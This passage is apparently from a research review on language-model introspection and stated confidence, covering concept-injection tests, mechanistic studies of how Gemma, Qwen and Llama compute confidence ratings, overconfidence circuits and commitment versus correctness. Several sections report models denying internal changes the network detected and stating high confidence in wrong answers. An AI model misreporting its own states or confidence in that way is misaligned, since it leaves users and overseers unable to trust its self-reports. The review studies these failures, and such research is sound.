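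Lederman and Mahowald controlled for a bias toward "yes" more strictly than Lindsey did, using questions that more closely resembled the injection question. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so they concentrated on layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it detected a feeling of having hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some detection remained after these controls, but a raw detection rate clearly overstates it.

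### Anomaly detection and the two requirements

A model might answer "yes" because it detects something unusual, whatever the cause. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials where Lindsey had altered it, so the results cannot show whether the model detected the alteration itself or only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone and uses the prompt to push the model toward a concept, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by the concept's name.

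The table shows how often three of their models reported an injection when the only options were "injection" and "no injection".

| What the researchers did | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered the activations | 35.8% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 32.9% | 48.5% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection far more often when the concept came from the prompt than when it was actually injected. Four of the five models frequently mistook prompted concepts for injected ones, including Gemma, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported anything.

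When models have only two options, calling the prompt an injection is an understandable mistake, since the text does put a thought into the conversation. The researchers therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, but the models still didn't reliably distinguish the two. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation. It labeled only 17% of the prompt trials as injections, so it could partly tell them apart, but with the main wording it performed near chance.

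The settings may have disadvantaged some models. Gemma's detection rate of 11% is well below the 39% that another team obtained from the same model by injecting at a different layer. A model might also monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Their result shows that a model can succeed in the original experiment without being specifically sensitive to altered activations.

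Singh and colleagues set two requirements for introspection in the strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Concept injection satisfies the first by design. The second requires the report to come from a representation *about* the model's own states, such as "my normal processing was disturbed". Singh and colleagues compare this to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only uses them. It is not enough for a report to depend on the model's activations, because judging whether a sentence is cheerful also depends on them, and nobody would call that introspection.

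Accurate reports cannot show that a model meets this second requirement, because a rule that only checks a threshold could also produce them. Passing the three-option test would not be enough either. Stronger evidence would include a signal that generalizes across different kinds of disturbance and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging.

The critique does not rule out a weaker form of introspection that works by inference. On some philosophical accounts, people learn about their own minds by the same reasoning they apply to other people's, or answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A model could do the same without any special ability to inspect its activations.

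Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on that change, doesn't pass through the model's earlier output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Both sides accept that some models' reports depend on states that the text doesn't reveal.

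### How the report arises inside the network

Zou and colleagues built a task that is harder to pass by saying "yes". They altered a model's activations at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked for the word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not use its own writing as a clue. Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, accuracy on altered trials was 54% for a small Qwen model, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B. Random guessing among the positions would give 10%. However, the researchers had first selected the concepts that worked best, and the models were not always reliable when nothing had been altered. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered trials.

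They then traced the reports to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One group affected whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the later heads toward a different word, the model usually reported that word instead, though Gemma did so less consistently.

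Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a different two-stage mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in the later layers promote the answer "No". An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the "No" features so the model can report a change. When the researchers reset the later features to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still often name the concept when they forced it to guess, so detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms.

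This default "No" seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The team also tested another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at different stages of training. Its false alarms fell to nearly zero only after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, because training it to imitate good responses had not been enough. Preference training can therefore help a model report an internal change accurately, even though it often rewards confident answers.

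Post-training may also teach models to deny changes that the network has detected. Removing a refusal-related direction from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which usually denied that a concept had been injected earlier in the conversation. Its middle layers carried clear signs of the injection, but these faded toward the output. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

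These circuits may have a fairly easy task. As Rubin and colleagues found with altered sentences, a probe can locate the change long before the model can report it. The probe worked even on an untrained network with random weights, where it was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for chance. A strong injection leaves a trace that is easy to read, so locating one is weak evidence of access to subtler states. The reports also depended heavily on where the injection occurred. The fully trained base model located 90% of changes made at the first layer but only 38% of those made six layers later, although the changes were equally strong relative to typical activations.

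### Labels computed from a model's own activations

In other experiments, researchers ask models to report measurements of their activations but don't alter those activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral behavior. They chose a direction in the network's activations, measured where each sentence fell along it, and turned the measurement into one of two labels. The model saw a series of labeled sentences and had to label a new one.

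Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on a direction in its activations that separated moral from immoral sentences. It was less accurate on the directions along which its activations varied most, and worse still on those with less variation. The researchers concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

But a label computed from activations may also be predictable from the text. If the direction separates moral sentences from immoral ones, the model can succeed by judging whether each sentence is moral. Singh and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the moral labels before finding the direction. The new direction was still real in the network's activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

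For directions chosen by variation, simple classifiers did at least as well as the model when trained on the raw representations of the words, before any layer of the network had processed the sentence. The task therefore doesn't require privileged access, although a model could still be using its activations to reach the same labels.

The same objection applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). Its prompts contradicted facts the model knew, for instance by stating that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX. The model had to predict how strongly its activations represented the true answer or the false one. For the true answer, Gemma 3 27B chose the right one of three categories in 48% of cases, while a classifier that saw only the names of two entities from each case got 57%. The comparison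 isn't quite even, since the classifier had 450 training cases and the model saw 30 examples, but it shows how well the names alone predict the right category. One possible reason is that the model knows facts about famous entities more firmly.

Experimenters can remove such clues by making the internal property arbitrary. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between products, such as apartments, according to random weights for features like size and price. The training examples never stated the weights, yet the model's reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Untrained models' guesses were close to useless. Singh and colleagues describe this study as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. However, the model may have learned a fact about its preferences during training, which it could recall without monitoring any particular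 decision.

### Reports of sampling temperature

A higher sampling temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so it picks unlikely tokens more often. An earlier study treated a model's correct report of its own temperature as a simple case of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and others for a "crazy" one.

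The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging the temperature used for their own sentences than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Neither group did better than chance, so the comparison mainly shows that neither could do the task.

Temperature is hard for a network to detect because it affects the choice of token only after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could still have detected it by checking whether its sentence contained words it had assigned low probabilities. That check would use something close to the answer probability, and the models either didn't make it or couldn't turn it into a correct report.

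### Implications for stated confidence

Concept injection experiments show that a model's words can depend on an internal state that no reader could infer from the prompt, which makes it more plausible that its stated confidence could too. But models' access to their internal states is unreliable even in this favorable setting, where the change is large, artificial and announced in advance. The experimenters also did not ask the models how likely their answers were to be right.

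A model that can report one internal state may also be unable to report another. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report quantities such as the activity of a single neuron. After training on natural values, the reports were usually accurate, but many did not match the new value when the researchers replaced the neuron's activity. The models had learned to rely on other signals that normally accompany that activity, which the researchers call causal bypass. Training on replaced values as well largely fixed this, but the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training.

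Confidence training could produce the same bypass if the model learned to base its stated confidence on the difficulty of the question instead of its own uncertainty. Tang and colleagues also point out the reverse problem, that a model could report injected values but not natural ones. Such a model is detecting anomalies, so success with injections doesn't show that a model can read the ordinary signals behind an answer.

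Macar and colleagues compared the injected concepts that Gemma detected with those it missed. The direction that separated the two groups was associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. They suggest that this direction may capture something like confidence. However, it describes differences between injected concepts, and they did not test whether it predicts which questions Gemma gets right.

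A model may not need introspection in the strong sense to state its confidence. It could answer "how sure are you?" by considering how well its answer holds up, an inferential route that Singh and colleagues leave open. If that process drew on private signals, such as how easily the network retrieved a fact, the model would still be reporting its own uncertainty. Its stated confidence could also be useful even if it couldn't identify what was wrong, much as Qwen could detect an injection but guess "apple".

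A general sense that something is off would be unreliable if odd prompts could also trigger it. Gemma's mistakes in the gaslight condition suggest that they can. A model might state low confidence because a question is strangely worded, even if its answer is stable and correct. To find out which signals a model uses when it states its confidence, researchers have to alter those signals directly and see whether the stated number changes.

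## How the confidence statement is computed inside the network

Kumaran and colleagues altered these signals directly, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, to test two hypotheses about when the model computes its confidence. Under the first, just-in-time computation, the model would do this only when asked for a rating, by going back over the question and the answer. Under the second, cached retrieval, it would automatically form an estimate as it completes the answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked.

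If nothing in the network represents confidence until the model is asked for it, the stated number could be little more than a plausible reply, as the imitation explanation suggests. An estimate that exists before the request must come from something else.

### The post-answer and reporting positions

Gemma first answered several thousand trivia questions. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. Gemma had to reply with only a rating.

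The experiments focused on two tokens in this prompt, the line break right after the answer (the post-answer position) and the final colon, where the network produces the rating (the reporting position). A language model's activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the network has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If Gemma works out its confidence only on request, the activations there should contain no confidence estimate for the researchers to alter.

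Gemma processes each token through 62 layers, so the order of the layers can also show the order of events. A stored estimate should appear at the line break in earlier layers and at the colon in later ones.

### Interventions on the stored estimate

The researchers began with steering. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers with the highest ratings and subtracted the average over 25 with the lowest. They used only correct answers, so the resulting direction could not simply separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Adding this direction to the activations at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

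The researchers next used patching to test whether a position holds enough information to produce the rating. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other prompts, so Gemma no longer had access to the answer, and its ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it brought back none. A full recovery was unlikely because nothing else in the prompt had been restored.

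Ablation tests whether a position is necessary for the rating. The researchers replaced the activations at a position with their average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers, which removes whatever was specific to the current answer. Doing this at the line break partly disrupted the ratings.

The swap experiment gives the most specific evidence. The researchers took the activations at the line break after a low-rated answer and put them in the same place after a high-rated one. Gemma's rating fell, although its prompt still contained the original question and answer. The opposite swap raised the rating. Inserting activations from any other answer might disturb the network, so the researchers also swapped activations between answers with similar ratings. These swaps had less effect.

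The table shows the layers at which each intervention had its largest effect.

| Intervention | Post-answer position | Reporting position | Token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Layers 21–25 | Layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Layer 25 | After layer 30 | No effect |
| Ablation | Layer 25 | After layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap | Layer 26 | Later than at the post-answer position | No effect |

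The order fits cached retrieval. The interventions probably did not work just by disturbing the network, because at the next token they changed the activations about as much but had no effect.

### The route from the answer to the rating

Using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions so that one token could not read another. Blocking the colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from reading an irrelevant token. Blocking the colon from reading the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came in earlier layers. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

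However, each of these blocks left most ratings unchanged. With the longer original prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them. In that prompt, blocking every later token from reading the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings. When only the line break could read it, 20% changed. The line break carries much of the information but not all of it, and Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

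### What the stored estimate contains

The stored estimate might still be a copy of the answer probability. To check, the researchers calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the average, the minimum and the first token's value. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The paper's appendix shows that activations at the post-answer position explained a further 38%.

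The comparison somewhat favors the activations, because a probe can combine thousands of numbers while the other model had only six. The 38% also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best, so some of this information may not affect the rating. Still, the gap is large, and another experiment supports the same conclusion.

That experiment used the last token before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a readout of those probabilities, altering the activations there should change the stated confidence. Steering, patching and ablation at this position had no effect. Probes also explained much less of the variance in the rating there than at the line break, about 20% compared with 75% in an analysis that tuned the probes differently.

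This result may not extend to multiple-choice questions, where a model can evaluate the options before choosing one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before Gemma chose an option explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence. Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none.

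Gemma's stated confidence therefore draws on more than its answer probability, but it was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

### Other prompts and models

The main results held when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and when the questions came from MMLU or a set of math problems. Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly, although steering affected it less.

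Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, gave a more mixed result. Patching and swapping activations at its post-answer position changed its ratings, but ablation there had no effect. Probes could also read the rating from the reasoning text the model writes before answering, and by the last token they did about as well as at the post-answer position. The model could probably still get the information from the reasoning text when the researchers removed it from the post-answer position. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few low ratings to study.

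There is related evidence that a reasoning model's internal state right after an answer can matter more than the wording of its reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) added a confidence direction at the last token of a proposed answer. This was a more reliable way to change whether the model went back on the answer than rewriting the confidence expressed in its reasoning.

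### Copying, reading out and reading

These experiments are evidence against the simplest form of imitation, in which a model gives a usual number whenever someone asks how sure it is. Gemma forms an estimate before anyone asks for a rating, and changing that estimate changes the rating even when the text stays the same.

The network could still be imitating people in a subtler way. If it simulates a writer, the stored estimate could represent how sure that writer would be, which need not match the answer probability. Researchers could investigate this by telling the model to respond confidently or uncertainly and checking whether the stored estimate changes or only the final wording does. Kumaran and colleagues list this among the experiments they have not done.

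The estimate could also be a judgment that any capable reader would make. The researchers supplied Gemma's answer as text in the second prompt. They argue that this makes no difference, because a network's activations depend only on the preceding text, not on whether the network wrote it. But the activations are strictly the same only if all the preceding text is identical, and the prompt in which Gemma wrote its answers began with the confidence instructions. More importantly, if the activations are the same, Gemma would form the same estimate about an identical answer written by someone else. The study did not test whether Gemma's estimate predicts its mistakes better than an outsider's does.

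Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) show in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that Gemma can evaluate answers it did not give. They asked it whether its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions were correct, and also showed it wrong answers from elsewhere. They used d′, which is zero for guessing and rises with accuracy, to measure how well it told right answers from wrong ones. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers and between 2.57 and 5.08 on the others, depending on how plausible they were. It accepted 68% of its own wrong answers. As in the original P(True) experiments, the model was worse at judging its own answers.

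The estimate could still include private information, such as whether Gemma retrieved the relevant fact from memory. The follow-up study also found that the post-answer activations predicted Gemma's corrections even after the researchers controlled for P(IK), so the estimate contains more than the probability that Gemma knows the answer. But the extra information could come from the words of the answer, which an outsider can also read.

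### Whether the evaluation is second-order

Both studies describe Gemma's confidence as second-order, meaning partly independent of the signal that produced the answer. As some support for this, the follow-up found that among Gemma's wrong answers, stated confidence predicted whether Gemma would reject the answer when asked to check it, with an AUROC of 0.74. The answer's log-probabilities predicted this no better than chance (0.48), while probes on the post-answer activations reached 0.96.

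The last figure is less surprising than it looks, because the probe predicts Gemma's verdict from activations that the network then uses to produce it. Stated confidence and the verdict are also judgments of the same text by the same network, so they should agree somewhat even if neither is very accurate.

The network doesn't appear to have a separate component for detecting errors. When Kumaran and colleagues ablated the post-answer position alone, Gemma detected errors as well as before. Ablating the last token of the answer impaired detection more, and ablating both positions impaired it most in some of the middle layers. The two positions seem to carry overlapping information.

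Singh and colleagues require a representation of the model's own states as well as partial independence. An evaluation of how well "form" answers a question about a hare's nest is about hares rather than the model's states. The lack of any effect at the position that generates the answer makes this problem worse, because evidence that the evaluation is separate from the process that produced the answer weakens the case that it monitors that process. A proofreader, for example, can check a text without knowing anything about the author's state of mind. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether what they found is introspection in a stronger sense.

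### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

An internal estimate that determines the rating may also be only weakly related to the model's chance of being right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the two in models of seven to eight billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question from the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and recorded how often it was right. They trained a probe to predict this success rate from the activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the success rates, so the activations contained good information about accuracy before the model began to answer.

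A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating. Each probe defines a direction in the network's activations, and the similarity of two directions can be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02, so the accuracy and confidence directions are nearly unrelated.

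Two quantities can be correlated even if their directions are perpendicular, just as height and weight are correlated even though a chart plots them on perpendicular axes. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests on groups of ten directions for each quantity. Removing all ten accuracy directions from the activations left 96% to 99% of the probe's ability to predict stated confidence. The strongest correlation they found between combinations of the two groups' directions was 0.40, and it was lower in most layers. So the model's stated confidence was related to its information about accuracy, but only weakly.

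Miao and Ungar compared the direction in the network's activations from low to high stated confidence with the direction from low to high accuracy. The cosine between the two reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for an answer and a rating together. At −0.63, activations typical of high confidence pointed partly away from those typical of high accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination, and suggest that the network treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of confidence.

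The experiment's design makes that explanation doubtful. The joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the researchers used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Any interference would have to come from preparing to solve the problem, not from written reasoning.

The findings also don't contradict the evidence for a stored estimate in Gemma. With the confidence-only prompt, Qwen had no answer to evaluate, so its rating was a forecast of whether it could solve the problem. Gemma rated a finished answer, which gives a model much more information to use.

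Another part of the study offers some evidence of imitation. To build a steering direction, Miao and Ungar added notes to the confidence prompt, one of which told the model to assume that it was probably wrong. They then contrasted the activations for high and low confidence ratings of the same question, so the activations differed in how the prompt told the model to present itself, not in how hard the question was. Adding the resulting direction raised Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on math problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Stated confidence can therefore change separately from the model's chance of being right, as expected if part of that confidence depends on the kind of speaker the prompt describes.

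### Hedges, abstention and numbers

The form of the statement also matters. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small Qwen3-4B model short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The pencil must be in the blue box if the puzzle rules out red and white, but only might be there if it rules out white alone. The model could express its uncertainty by using a word such as "might", saying "I don't know", or giving a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

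The researchers then looked inside the network for features (recurring patterns of activity) that pushed the model toward "might" or "could". The model produced certain-sounding answers by default, through many features that were active in both kinds of story, and expressed uncertainty only when a small set of dedicated features overrode that default. Suppressing 20 of the dedicated features cut correct hedging from 99% to zero, while suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing.

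The table shows how often the model wrongly expressed certainty and what happened in those cases when the researchers tripled the activity of the 20 uncertainty features.

| Form of expression | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The same internal features affected hedging and abstention but barely changed the numerical score. When the model was overconfident, it gave the token "5", the highest score, an average probability of 95%, so the features could do little to change the result. A model can thus have a working signal of uncertainty that affects its wording and still give the highest score.

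Some of the difference may come from the prompts. The prompt for numerical scores asked how confident the model was about "the answer" without first having it give one. The researchers also chose the features for their effect on words like "might", so a weaker effect on digits is less surprising. The puzzles also don't test privileged access, since anyone who reads the story can see whether it settles the question.

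### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce high confidence ratings after wrong answers. They studied two models with three billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its tendency to give high ratings by comparing its raw scores for numbers such as 90 with those for numbers such as 20.

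They then replaced a confident wrong answer with the right one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases, the preference for high numbers fell sharply. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections in the network produced the original confidence. Fewer than 1% of the connections accounted for most of the effect, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and later layers and acted at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. In Qwen, only about three of the ten most important components were also among the ten most important for retrieving facts.

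A control experiment with Qwen showed what this circuit responds to. In one example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the researchers tried four kinds of replacement. The preference for high numbers started at about 10 on their scale.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in different words | political leader | −8.24 |
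| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as the right one did. The circuit seems to respond to whether the answer in the prompt matches the model's own, so the number it produces is closer to a measure of the model's commitment to its answer than of the answer's correctness.

This describes only part of the models' stated confidence, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the right answer lowered it. In another group of cases, where the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The networks therefore also contain components that can favor a true answer over a false one.

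Weakening the overconfidence circuit lowered Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on questions about obscure facts from 0.57 to 0.02. But in a similar comparison, a standard statistical correction to the stated numbers reached 0.01 without changing the network. The lower ECE is therefore not evidence that stated confidence got better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How an internal estimate can produce a poor report

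Cacioli interprets the work on stored estimates, separate directions and overconfidence circuits as evidence of a readout failure, in which the network has useful information but does not report it accurately. A confidence report can come from an internal estimate and still be poor. Suppose a network stores estimates of 90%, 60% and 30% for three answers. If its later layers convert each estimate s to 80 + s/5 and round the result to the nearest ten, the model states 100%, 90% and 90%.

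If an experimenter replaced the 30% estimate with the 90% one, the stated number would rise from 90% to 100%. The experimenter would rightly conclude that the report depends on the stored estimate. But a user would see only high numbers and couldn't use them to tell the second answer from the third. In a real network, circuits like the one Zhao and colleagues found could produce the high starting point, and habits learned from human writing could produce the rounding.

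Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, found that Qwen3-4B had information about its errors that it barely used when stating its confidence. After solving math problems, the model stated "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it was confident, and 97.5% of these statements were "yes". A probe could often detect from the activations just before the statement that the answer was wrong. When the probe predicted an error, the researchers adjusted the strength of attention heads in the next few layers. This changed 82% of the "yes" statements about wrong answers to "no", along with 11% of those about correct answers. The AUROC for the probability of "yes" rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but in Gemma 3 4B it rose only from 0.77 to 0.82.

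Some of that gain came from the probe, which the researchers had trained on graded answers and used to decide when to intervene. The information may also have been available to an outsider, who could have checked the brief solution the model had written out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly reports that probes could detect when a model was working from a corrupted intermediate result, but the model's stated confidence depended mainly on whether the final output looked plausible.

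A better readout would not fix every error, because the stored estimate can be wrong. When Gemma accepted one of its own mistakes, its post-answer activations usually indicated acceptance too, so a faithful report of them would have been confident and wrong.

Miao and Ungar also tried to correct the readout by steering the model's stated confidence toward a target set for each question with their accuracy probe. On math problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral. But the probe's information came from the network before the model began to answer, when much of it may have been about how hard the question looked. So correcting the readout can make stated confidence much more accurate without giving it any information that an outsider lacks.

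## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or readiness to stand by an answer

Even if a model's confidence rating comes from an internal estimate, that estimate might represent how ready the model is to stand by its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. The two usually go together, but a quiz contestant may commit to a familiar name that is no more likely to be right than the alternatives. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran, tests whether stated confidence more closely follows readiness to stand by an answer or correctness.

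### Answering, rating and committing

Kumaran adapted the design from experiments on rodents. The animal smells a mixture of two odors and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial, and researchers treat its willingness to wait as a measure of its confidence.

In the version for language models, the model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence, either on a ten-step verbal scale or from 0 to 100. In another prompt, it sees the question and answer again and chooses whether to commit or abstain. Committing sends the answer to a fictitious user, while abstaining replaces it with "I don't know". The model isn't told about this decision before it gives its rating, and the final prompt doesn't include the rating, so the model can't simply act on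 the rating it gave.

The main tests used four models without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. They answered SimpleQA questions with four options and science and engineering questions with up to ten. For comparison, Kumaran recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option and rescaled it using separate questions to improve its calibration.

All four models abstained more often on their wrong answers than on their right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the decision to commit to an answer was itself a weak guide to correctness.

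### The gap between commitment and correctness

Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal predicted the two outcomes and took the difference:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model committed to had received higher confidence than one it withheld. The table gives the SimpleQA results, with confidence stated on the verbal scale.

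| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Answer probability: correctness | Answer probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's confidence ratings barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but they predicted well which answers it would stand by. The model's answer probability predicted both outcomes about equally well.

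The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average gap for the answer probability, which was available in 23 combinations, was close to zero. The larger set includes four reasoning models, which had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations. The combinations reuse the same models and questions, so they are not independent tests.

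The contrast was clearer in some models than in others. On SimpleQA, the answer probability also had a gap, of +0.14 in Gemma 3 and +0.10 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap on the verbal scale was only slightly larger than its answer-probability gap, at +0.12, but its numerical ratings had a gap of +0.24.

The result held when the wording of the final prompt changed. The standard version warned that some questions had no correct option and advised the model to play safe. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for verbal ratings remained positive for all four models on both question sets.

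### Why an honest estimate can also produce a gap

A gap between the AUROC for abstention and the AUROC for correctness does not by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of four confidence levels, 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and its success rate at each level matches its stated confidence. It commits to every answer above 60% and withholds the rest, so its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC for correctness is 0.76, because every confidence level includes both right and wrong answers. This perfectly calibrated model therefore has a gap of 0.24, which is larger than the average in the experiments.

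Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the noisy-estimate account, stated confidence is an imperfect reading of the evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when its confidence falls below a cutoff. In the commitment account, stated confidence is the sum of that evidence and a readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Both accounts predict a positive gap.

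### Removing what the two signals share

To distinguish between the two accounts, Kumaran used the answer probability as a stand-in for the evidence. He used a linear regression to predict each confidence rating from the answer probability, then subtracted the prediction from the rating to get the part it couldn't explain. If the noisy-estimate account is right, this remainder should be random error that predicts neither abstention nor correctness. If the commitment account is right, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

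For ratings on the verbal scale, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, as the commitment account predicts. Also removing the effects of actual correctness and question difficulty made little difference. The weakest result was again for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where the remainder's AUROC for abstention was 0.54.

Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the answer probability whatever stated confidence could explain. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The two remainders therefore predicted abstention about equally well, but the one from stated confidence was almost no help in predicting correctness.

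In four of the eight combinations, the remainder of stated confidence had an AUROC for correctness below 0.5, meaning that it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The subtraction can produce this reversal on its own, though Kumaran treats it as strong evidence against the noisy-estimate account. If a model gives almost every answer the same rating, the remainder will be highest where the answer probability is lowest. This seems to have happened with Gemma 4's numerical ratings on the science and engineering questions, where more than 98% of the ratings were 100. The answer probability had an AUROC of 0.80 there, so reversing its ranking would give 0.20, close to the remainder's 0.22.

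A deeper problem is where the error in the noisy-estimate account comes from. If it arises only while the model is writing its rating, it can't affect a decision made in another prompt. But a model might misjudge its answer in the same way both times. For example, it might generate a wrong name with only modest probability, yet overestimate the chance that the name is correct whenever it rereads the name. This would raise both its rating and its willingness to commit, for reasons unrelated to whether the name was right.

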